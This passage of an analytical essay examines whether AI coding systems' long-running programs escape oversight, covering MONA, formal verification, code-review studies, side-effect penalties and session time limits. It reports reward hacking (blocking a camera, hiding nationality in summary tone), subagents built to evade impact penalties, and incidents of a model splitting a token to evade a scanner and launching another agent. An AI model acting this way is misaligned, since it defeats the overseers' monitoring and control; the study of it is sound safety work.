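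The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gains 1 point when a box goes in and loses 0.01 on any other step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. The team's released data show that, in the version trained with a neural network, ordinary training ended with the agent cheating in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

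The overseer has to base approval on a prediction of an action's results, before seeing them. In one variation on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the overseer based approval on the result. The model soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, so the cheating returned even though the scoring was still short-term.

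MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, and the researchers offer no guarantee against longer schemes. An agent may take the first step of a longer scheme by accident because that step scores well for some other reason, much as a system might install a restart supervisor because it helps during the first hour. MONA can also reduce performance, since an overseer may not approve of a brilliant move that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

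Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with something closer to what developers would have in practice. He trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, and used the difference as approval. His best run had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. An agent that rarely does the task as intended may have little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is not very reassuring. Heath's runs were also very short, at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and he repeated few of them. His results don't settle whether MONA works with imperfect approval.

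### Asking for a lasting service

None of the three environments involved a program that kept running, but MONA's rules have fairly clear consequences for one. If a MONA agent wrote the shopkeeper's price-cutting program, the agent would get no reward from the prices the program set next month. Training would therefore give it no reason to add a hidden function whose benefits came later. The agent would still build the program, because the overseer would approve of something that looked likely to work next month, so MONA does not limit how long the agent's programs last.

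A scheduled job also fits poorly with MONA's use of the step as the unit of control. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in one of them. Adding a line to a cron table is already a very small step, and splitting it further would not shorten its effects, because the schedule determines how long they last.

Watching the service for a month before approving it would give the overseer better information, but it would also extend the feedback window to a month and tie the reward to actual consequences, which MONA is meant to avoid. MONA does allow elaborate predictions, so an overseer could commission a research project or set up a prediction market on how the program will behave. The result then depends on how well people can judge a long-running program in advance.

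Basing approval on how code is expected to perform years ahead also has a drawback, which follows from Carlsmith's argument about rewarding a system for expected long-term results. An overseer who rewards code they expect to still work in five years may get an agent that predicts the overseer's opinion well, or one that cares about what happens over those five years. Both agents would write the same code and earn the same approval as long as the overseer judges well.

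## Whether a lasting program can be judged on delivery

An overseer who approves code in advance has to predict how it will behave, as does anyone who accepts a scheduled job. P3 is the premise that reviewers can judge a system's code on its merits when the system delivers it. This is plausible for a repair to an invoice program, since the reviewer can run the program and check the invoice. A job that will run for years is harder to judge because it will do most of its work in conditions nobody can observe yet.

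Reviewers can read the code, test it, or prove that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. Each method shows something different about how the program will behave months later.

### Reading

Someone who reads a program can see instructions that have not run yet, such as a line that acts only on 31 December. Anyone who reads the folder job can also tell that in ten years' time it will delete files more than 30 days old, but they could not learn about the contracts from the code.

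An experiment at Anthropic shows how much it helps a code reviewer to know what a program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of open-source libraries with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow. The model had three attempts to produce an input that triggered each bug. Its code review found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and 20 when the researchers told it the rules.

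AI reviewers are improving quickly. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15, though it may have remembered some of them. There were nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of these and ten of the other twelve.

All 21 bugs were in libraries for tasks such as storing data or compressing files, where the right answer changes little from year to year. For a lasting job, the rule that matters may depend on facts outside the code. Unless a reviewer knew that the folder job should delete only temporary files, the code alone would give them no reason to ask what would happen if someone put other files in the folder.

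### Twelve clean runs

Suppose a job runs every five minutes, and a reviewer watches its first hour. All 12 runs succeed. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A job with a failure rate above 22 per cent would complete all 12 runs in its first hour without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. A clean first hour is therefore good evidence against a rate that high, but it is compatible with any lower rate.

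| Clean runs | Time watched | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 hour | 22% | about 23,200 |
| 288 | 1 day | 1.03% | about 1,090 |
| 8,640 | 30 days | 0.035% | about 36 |
| 105,120 | 1 year | 0.0028% | about 3 |

The reviewer would have to watch about 315,000 clean runs over three years to show with the same confidence that the job fails no more than once a year on average. A developer who scores code by its first hour of use has much less evidence.

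A defender of P3 could fairly reply that these figures are upper limits, and that a reviewer who has seen hundreds of similar jobs run well can reasonably expect far fewer failures. But the calculation can also understate the risk, because it assumes that later runs resemble the first ones. Suppose a program runs every five minutes from 1 March 2024 and fails only on 29 February. It will run 420,480 times without a fault and then fail 288 times in one day. If the folder job runs on the same schedule and starts with a new, empty folder, no file will be old enough to delete for the first 30 days, so 8,640 clean runs will provide no evidence about what it deletes. Failures also cluster when a program's surroundings change. For example, every run after a password expires may fail.

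Testers don't have to wait for these conditions. They can set the clock to 29 February, fill the folder with old files or disconnect the network, and a single run may reveal the fault. But they can only test the conditions they think of. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests, which evidently did not check whether the data were still there afterwards.

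### The kill switch of Davis Lu

An author trying to pass the tests can choose a condition that the testers are unlikely to create. Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, until 2019. He began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, according to the US Justice Department's August 2025 press release, *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Some of his code overloaded servers until they crashed. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its central list of users. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

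On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The kill switch activated automatically and affected thousands of company users worldwide. His sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

While Lu's account was active, the kill switch locked nobody out, so an ordinary test of whether staff could log in would have passed. A tester could have triggered it only by disabling Lu's account. If the code had checked his account every five minutes since 4 August, the date by which the department says he had introduced malicious code, it would have run more than 10,000 times without locking anyone out. The formula above would then put its failure rate below 0.03 per cent.

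Reading the code would probably have worked better. The function's name alone might have made a colleague wonder why the company's systems depended on whether one employee's account was active.

A program written in good faith can have the same trigger by accident. A backup job that runs under an employee's account may stop when the company closes that account, even though it passed every test while the employee worked there. The important difference for P3 is that Lu had a motive to defeat the tests. A system that fits P2 would have no such motive, so testing is least reliable when P2 has failed and P3 has to provide the protection.

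### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The same limit applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete a contract. For any program Q that only does arithmetic, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then deletes a contract. The new program deletes a contract if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

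The theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular one. The water-tank controller has four states and two possible readings, so there are eight cases to check. A high reading always returns it to the state for zero low readings, each low reading moves it up by one state at most, and the pump runs only in the top state. Checking these cases shows that the pump will never run without three low readings in a row, however long the program runs.

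Reviewers can also accept only programs that are written in a limited language that makes checking possible, or that come with a proof. They can also use a tool that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", as long as they reject every program that gets "don't know". These restrictions would turn away some good programs, but P3 does not require reviewers to accept every good program. Rice's theorem therefore does not refute P3, although it rules out a perfect scanner for all programs.

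### Proofs and what they assume

*The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) compares a unit test to an experiment, because the test shows only that the code worked in the conditions tried. Formal verification uses a proof, which can cover every input. Someone writes the specification in a precise language and constructs a proof that the code satisfies it, and then a program such as Lean or Rocq checks each step.

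Defenders of P3 can point out that checking is often easier than writing, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. If AI systems can write such proofs with little human effort, reviewers won't have to read the proofs or trust the system that wrote them, because a small checking program will reject any invalid proof.

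Recent results in mathematics support this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

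Checkers can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that could let it accept a false proof. The post recommends further tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. Having several independent versions of the checker helps, because they are unlikely to share the same bug.

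AI-assisted verification has now been applied to a good deal of working software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Google DeepMind team used AI agents to verify the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Apple has published proofs that its implementations of two new cryptographic algorithms follow the official standards.

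Cryptography suits formal proof because its standards specify exactly what the code should compute, and the correct result will be the same in ten years. Most scheduled jobs have no such standard. The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications, and found that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A reviewer might ask for a proof that the folder job deletes only files more than 30 days old in one folder. The proof would be valid, and the job would still delete the contracts. A better specification would let the job delete only files created by one particular program, which would protect the contracts even though nobody had foreseen them. This counts in favour of P3, because a specification that limits what a program may touch can protect people in situations that its author never considered. But someone still has to write that specification, and the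 proof holds only while the computer's records of which program created each file are correct.

Every proof depends on assumptions about the program's environment. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the guarantees in Anthropic's project cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. They apply to programs that run a single thread in a modelled version of Linux. A proof about one component may also leave out the code around it. Tom's Hardware notes that if code added elsewhere in the app copied users' messages, the Signal proof would probably not catch it.

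Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents to prove 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. Humans kept authority over the specifications. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in liblzma that one of the project's maintainers had apparently planted. The attacker hid the malicious code in test files, and the build process inserted it into the finished library. Even a sound proof about the decoder's source code would not have ruled this out.

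Buyers may not know which parts of a program a proof covers. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company that promotes formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives Symbolic Software's side of the dispute. Both claims could be true if the vulnerabilities were in the unverified parts of the libraries.

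Proofs also need maintenance when code changes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes these updates as frequent and tedious, and proposes giving much of the work to AI agents. An abandoned job doesn't have this problem because nobody edits it. Its proof remains valid for the environment in the specification, but the job may no longer be running in that environment.

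### What happens to AI-written code after people accept it

P3 assumes that reviewers do the judging, but they may be too busy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, and merging it means accepting it. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of new ones as AI-authored.

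The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. About half were still approved without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent and replaced some of the human review. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, so the decline was not because reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular.

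The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A 14-day window would also have missed the folder job's deletions, because the job deletes nothing from a new folder for a month. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may not have automated review so quickly.

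Studies of open-source software follow code for longer, but their results differ. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories over a year. At any given time after merging, developers changed or removed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changes that fixed defects were 1.49 times as frequent for agents' lines as for human lines. Another study, cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that a fix followed 3.68 per cent of agents' pull requests within 30 days, a higher share than for human pull requests.

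Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally went unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, people changed its code sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when the analysis treated every line as independent. Lines in one repository often change together, and only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference once the analysis allowed for that. Xia and Miller's result about defects also depended on how they classified the reason for each change.

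The bigger difficulty for P3 is that these studies measure whether people edit code, not whether it works. Code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has noticed that it doesn't. The folder job would count as a complete success by this measure, since its code stayed the same while it deleted the contracts. People also maintain the repositories in these studies, and Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the later changes to agents' code. A job that an agent adds to a cron table on a customer's machine may get no such attention and would not appear in any of these datasets.

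## Counting effects that come after the last action

Researchers who study how long code survives count edits, which a repository records automatically. There is no such record of a program's effects on the world, so someone has to compare the world with the program to the world without it, for as long as the program keeps acting. AI safety researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to limit the side effects of AI agents. The designer of an agent that carries a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, but can't list everything else it should leave alone. One solution is to reduce the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings.

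Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices in designing such a penalty: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure of distance from it. In slightly simplified form, the agent receives at step t

r_t − β·d(s_t, b_t),

where r_t is the reward for the task, s_t is the actual state of the world, b_t is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and β sets how much the penalty counts.

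A crude distance measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. If a folder holds three files and there is no backup, deleting one file gets the same full penalty of 1 as deleting all three, so an agent that has to delete one has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures the fraction of states the agent has put out of reach. Each of the three files may be present or absent, which makes eight possible states, and an agent with a full folder can reach all of them. After one deletion it can reach four, for a penalty of 0.5, and after three deletions it can reach only one, for a penalty of 0.875.

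*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a broader measure, attainable utility. It takes a set of other goals the agent might have had and adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one, counting both gains and losses.

### Three baselines

Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and N^k(s) the state after k such steps. The three main baselines are

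starting state: b_t = s_0

inaction: b_t = N^t(s_0)

stepwise inaction: b_t = N(s_{t−1}).

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began, so it penalises changes that the agent did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. With this baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the sushi cannot be restored once the customer has eaten it.

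The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can encourage an agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. A coding system with the same incentive might repair an invoice program, pass the tests and then restore the bug.

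Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes only what the agent's latest action changed, compared with doing nothing for that step. Each change is penalized once, and reversing it later does not cancel the penalty. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

That zero is a problem when an action has delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the agent is doing nothing, and doing nothing would have led to the same broken vase, so the one-step comparison never counts the breakage.

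The same happens with the job that deletes files more than 30 days old. Suppose each step is a day, and an agent installs the job on the day somebody saves a new file. That day's comparison shows an extra line in the cron table and no missing files. The agent then does nothing, so the actual state matches the baseline on every later day, including the day about a month later when the job deletes the file.

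An inaction rollout is a simulation of what happens next if the agent does nothing more. To judge an action, the designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state that would have followed inaction, then compares them k steps ahead:

N^k(s_t) with N^(k+1)(s_{t−1}).

For the folder job, the two rollouts differ by one cron entry at first and by a missing file when k reaches 31. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the predicted deletion when it installs the job.

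Turner and colleagues show how large the difference can be with an agent that can disable its own off-switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the measure asks how long it could stay on. At the first step, disabling the switch hardly changes this, because the agent could also wait and disable it at the second step. The penalty is 1. If the comparison is with actually being shut down, the penalty is

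1/(1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With γ at 0.996, their default, this comes to 250. Their version without rollouts failed the test.

A rollout also has to extend far enough into the future. Krakovna and colleagues include every future step but give step k a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k, so a permanent change that begins after k steps has a total weight of γ^k. With daily steps and γ at 0.996, a deletion 31 days away has a weight of 0.88. With five-minute steps and the same γ, the deletion is 8,928 steps away and its weight is less than a quadrillionth, so the same job would appear almost harmless. Turner and colleagues' rollouts stopped at the ninth step, which would cover only 45 minutes at five minutes a step.

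### The open door

Even a rollout that looks far enough ahead can create a bad incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. After it opens the door and steps outside, the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not remove the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking on to the shop adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to save the vase.

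To put invented numbers on this, let reaching the shop be worth 1, each step cost 0.01 and a broken vase cost 0.5. Leaving the door open takes two steps and closing it takes three. Ignoring any penalty for the door itself, the agent's total is:

| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | 1 − 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.03 − 0.5 = 0.47 |
| Inaction baseline from the start | 1 − 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |

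A measure that penalises changes in both directions, such as attainable utility, could make closing the door even less attractive, because the vase will now break by default and saving it counts as another change.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend what they call the initial mode, which runs the do-nothing policy from the start of the episode. This is the inaction baseline, not the starting-state baseline. In the initial mode, the agent is penalized only if the vase actually breaks, so it closes the door. A coding system that started a web server for a test would likewise have reason to stop the server before finishing.

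They accept that this also brings back unwanted offsetting, such as returning the rescued vase to the belt. Closing the door is good because an open door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task. They suggest making the task reward reflect this difference by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, not just for the moment when it lifts the vase.

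In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore side effects of the finished task. They add that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent which keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. A further problem for coding systems is that rewarding a system for every month its backup job keeps working would stretch the feedback window to months.

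*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, considers a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself within that period but not to reverse changes it made long ago. This seems right for software. Stopping a test server after five minutes is tidy, but removing a three-year-old job may break programs that now depend on it.

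The initial mode can also miss effects that occur after the episode ends. The vase in the door example breaks before the agent finishes, but the folder job deletes nothing until a month after its author's three-minute run. Krakovna and colleagues' measure is based on which other tasks an agent could still complete from the final state. An agent that started right away could remove the cron entry before any files were lost, so the penalty would be close to zero. To count the deletions, a designer would have to add a rollout at the end of the episode and compare N^k(s_T) with N^(T+k)(s_0), where T is the last step.

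### A robot that builds another robot

The agent in the door example leaves behind something passive. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked what happens if an agent leaves behind another agent. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button stands for a power the designer does not want the robot to gain. The penalty is based on how easily the robot itself could reach the red button, measured as γ^d, where d is its distance in moves. The robot starts 8 moves away, so if γ is 0.9, its ability starts at 0.43. A step towards the red button raises this to 0.48, for a penalty of about 0.05 under the stepwise baseline.

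The robot can build a second robot, its subagent, from three parts lying next to it. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever will earn the reward. Building the subagent doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and the two idle turns ensure that the subagent can't get in its way, so the penalty so far is zero. The first robot then does nothing forever, so its actual state always equals the stepwise baseline, and the penalty remains zero whatever the subagent does.

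Armstrong's earlier post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argues that this works for any distance measure, because the distance between a state and itself is zero. In a world without randomness, the argument is close to a proof. But it applies only to the one-step comparison, and rollouts change it.

If the rollouts assume that the first robot does nothing, and it really does nothing, the subagent cannot tell the simulated situation from the real one, so the rollouts show what it will actually do. If they assume that the first robot follows some other policy, the subagent can be programmed to behave well only while the robot follows that policy. The robot never follows it, so nothing restrains the subagent from the start.

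The inaction baseline constrains the subagent more, but not completely. In another version of the grid, the first robot can avoid the penalty only by taking a 28-turn route that stays at least eight squares from the red button. A subagent can walk straight past the red button and reach the blue one in 9 turns without penalty, because the measure still uses the first robot's distance. Building the subagent is therefore worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. The subagent must not step on the red button, but it can gain the ability to do so, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

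This trick requires the first robot to give up control of the subagent. If the robot could order the subagent onto the red button, its ability to get the button pressed would increase, and so would the penalty. A penalty on an agent's own power can therefore favour a program the agent can't redirect over one it can, although people would usually prefer to have the second kind on their machines.

Measures that refer only to the world do better. Armstrong calls these non-indexical, while indexical measures refer to what the agent itself could do. One proposal, the twenty billion questions, would track a huge list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. With the inaction baseline, such a measure counts a change equally whether the agent, a subagent or a script made it. A subagent also doesn't help the agent avoid penalties for lost abilities,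 such as relative reachability, if the baseline is inaction from the start. However, Naiff and Goel warn that an agent with much more power could cause large changes and still keep all its earlier options open.

### Does building the subagent cost enough?

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that rollouts do penalise building a subagent. A designer can choose the goals in the measure so that any active subagent will affect at least one of them. One such goal could be to reach any state other than the one just before the subagent existed. In a world where nothing else moves, that state continues for ever if the agent does nothing, but a subagent changes the world at least once, so the rollouts will differ.

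In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong replied that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. He also argued that the penalty for building a subagent must exceed the penalties for the alternatives to be enough. Doing nothing will always carry a lower penalty, but designers want the agent to act, so they will set β low enough for useful work to be worthwhile.

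Suppose completing a task gives a reward of 1, and doing it directly has a distance of 0.5 from the baseline, while building a subagent to do it has a distance of 0.2. The direct method is worthwhile only if 1 − 0.5β is above zero, so β must be less than 2. At any such value, the subagent scores higher, because 1 − 0.2β is larger. If β is raised, the direct method stops being worthwhile before the subagent does. These numbers are invented, but a subagent can control its effects more precisely than most other actions allow, so Armstrong thinks it plausible that building one would be among the useful actions with the smallest penalties.

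The commenter answered that the designer only needs to recognise the state before the agent built a subagent, not the subagent itself, and that the penalty will reflect whatever the subagent does in the rollouts. This seems to answer the first objection well, at least for measures that refer to the world. It doesn't settle the second, which depends on the size of the penalties in each case.

The commenter also conceded that the stepwise baseline can give an agent an extra reason to build subagents. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so each turn of the wheel differs sharply from inaction and is penalized. If the penalty is 1 for each turn and 5 for building an autopilot, the autopilot gives a lower total on any road with six or more bends. Similarly, an agent that looks after a website might incur a smaller penalty by installing a permanent repair job than by fixing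 each fault itself.

### Where a cron job belongs

A cron job falls between the open door and the subagent. An open door can't break the vase without wind, whereas a cron job has its own trigger and acts repeatedly. But the simplest cron jobs, such as Joe's reminder, are open-loop, like the boulder Armstrong uses to explain why a designer can't simply add the subagent's abilities to the penalty. If a robot sets a boulder rolling past the red button, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Programming can fix a subagent's path as firmly as momentum fixes the boulder's.

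For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask what the folder job could do if it had other goals. Designers can still predict what it will do by running a rollout with an accurate model. A closed-loop program is harder to predict. To simulate the job that undercuts a rival by a penny, the model also has to predict the rival's prices. A job that sends a goal to a language model every night is a subagent in nearly Armstrong's full sense, and its designer would have to simulate the language model as well.

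Most cron jobs could not evade a rollout as Armstrong's subagent does, because they don't check what their author is doing. Davis Lu's kill switch did check on him, so a rollout that assumed he would keep his job would have shown no damage.

Once the author has stopped, the one-step comparison assigns zero penalty to the door, the cron job and the subagent alike. So a monitor that scores an AI system's actions one at a time, and only by their immediate results, can miss all the later effects of a job, even if it scored the action that installed it. This follows from the definition of the baseline and does not require the system to have bad intentions or the job to be intelligent.

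### What the calculation needs to know

Krakovna and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that their measure gives an agent no reason to interfere with other events, but only in a world without randomness. They describe a room where a visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the visitor do this, but should not break the vase itself the rest of the time. The comparison between events with and without the agent therefore has to assume that the visitor would do the same thing in both. A programmer can ensure this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but nobody can rerun real events without the agent.

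The tests used small grids. In the largest, with three boxes and three coins, the exact version of the method ran out of memory. An approximate version averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty, but even a modest server has far more possible states than this grid.

The methods also need a known baseline. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be disastrous for an agent driving a car. For a coding system, the right baseline is often unclear. If an AI system had not written a company's backup job, a colleague might have written the same job the next day, or the company might have gone without backups. The effect attributed to the cron entry would be very different in these two cases.

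Rollouts need a model of the environment, and small differences between rollouts can grow. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather and even which people are born. If the penalty counts all such differences, every action seems to have an enormous effect and the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, an idea they trace to Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that did this.

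Naiff and Goel say that research on low-impact agents has paid too little attention to imperfect models. An agent that calculates its own penalty might also benefit from changing its model to predict small effects. They suggest training models on people's judgements of an action's impact, which would avoid the need for an exact formula. But people rating a new cron entry can consider only the effects they foresee, so their ratings would have the same weakness as a code review.

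For a scheduled job, engineers can approximate part of a rollout without a general model of the world. They can make two copies of a machine, install the job on one, advance both clocks by a year and compare the results. The comparison would reveal a forgotten web server as well as deleted files, but only under the conditions the engineers thought to test.

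## Limits on how long programs may run

An engineer who cannot predict what a job will do over the next year could instead make sure that it stops next week. This might rescue P4, the premise that a system's steering of the world stops when the system does. P4 is false for a thermostat or a price-cutting program, but the machines that host such programs could enforce a rule that makes something close to it true:

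- P4′: Everything the system starts ends within a set time, L, unless a person renews it.

Suppose a coding system works for 20 minutes and the limit L is 7 days. It starts all its programs before it stops, so a week later each one has either ended or is still running because a person renewed it. The system can therefore act for no longer than its episode plus L, except through programs that people renew.

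This conclusion is weaker than the one P4 was meant to support. It allows a week of steering, in which a job that runs every five minutes acts 2,016 times, and it sets no limit once people start renewing. But it doesn't depend on P2, because a system with long-term goals would face the same deadline, provided it couldn't get around the limit.

A program could get around the time limit by starting a chain of programs. A job could install a copy of itself on its sixth day, and the copy could do the same six days later. Ten such jobs would last two months without any of them breaking the rule. To prevent this, anything a program starts must inherit that program's remaining time. Agents sometimes start other agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that launched a second coding agent just to reach a command-line tool.

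The deadline also has to be set where the system can't change it. An end date written into a script won't stop a program that can edit the script. In another incident OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran.

### Ending programs at logout

Unix has long had a weak limit of this kind, the hangup signal, which a daemon avoids by detaching from its terminal. Systemd can enforce a stronger one. It places each login session in a control group, a set of processes that any new child joins automatically, so a program that forks twice and gives up its terminal stays in the group. If the administrator sets KillUserProcesses to "yes", systemd signals every process in the group to exit when the user logs out, then kills any that remain.

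In version 230, released in May 2016, systemd's developers made it the default to kill any processes left in a user's login session when the user logged out. One reply to *[ANNOUNCE] systemd v230* called the change invasive and complained that it broke screen, a program that lets people log out and return later to the same terminal session. People who started a long test or download before going home could no longer rely on finding it finished.

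The Fedora proposal *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* argues for adopting the new setting in that version of Linux. Forgotten processes use memory and can hold on to devices, so one user's leftover sound program can stop the next user from playing anything. The proposal concedes that the change breaks a long Unix tradition, but argues that the tradition arose because systems had no reliable way to track a session's processes. Users could still keep a program running by explicitly placing it in a separate systemd unit, which would leave a log entry and let administrators control it.

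A hostile program can also take the explicit step, unless the administrator forbids it. The setting therefore works better against forgotten programs than against ones somebody is trying to hide.

Debian restored the old default within the month, according to siduction's *Debian fell over* (2016), while siduction, a smaller system based on Debian, chose "yes". Fedora accepted the change for release 25, then postponed it, and finally dropped it in 2019, according to the tracking entry Kurik opened, *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* (2016).

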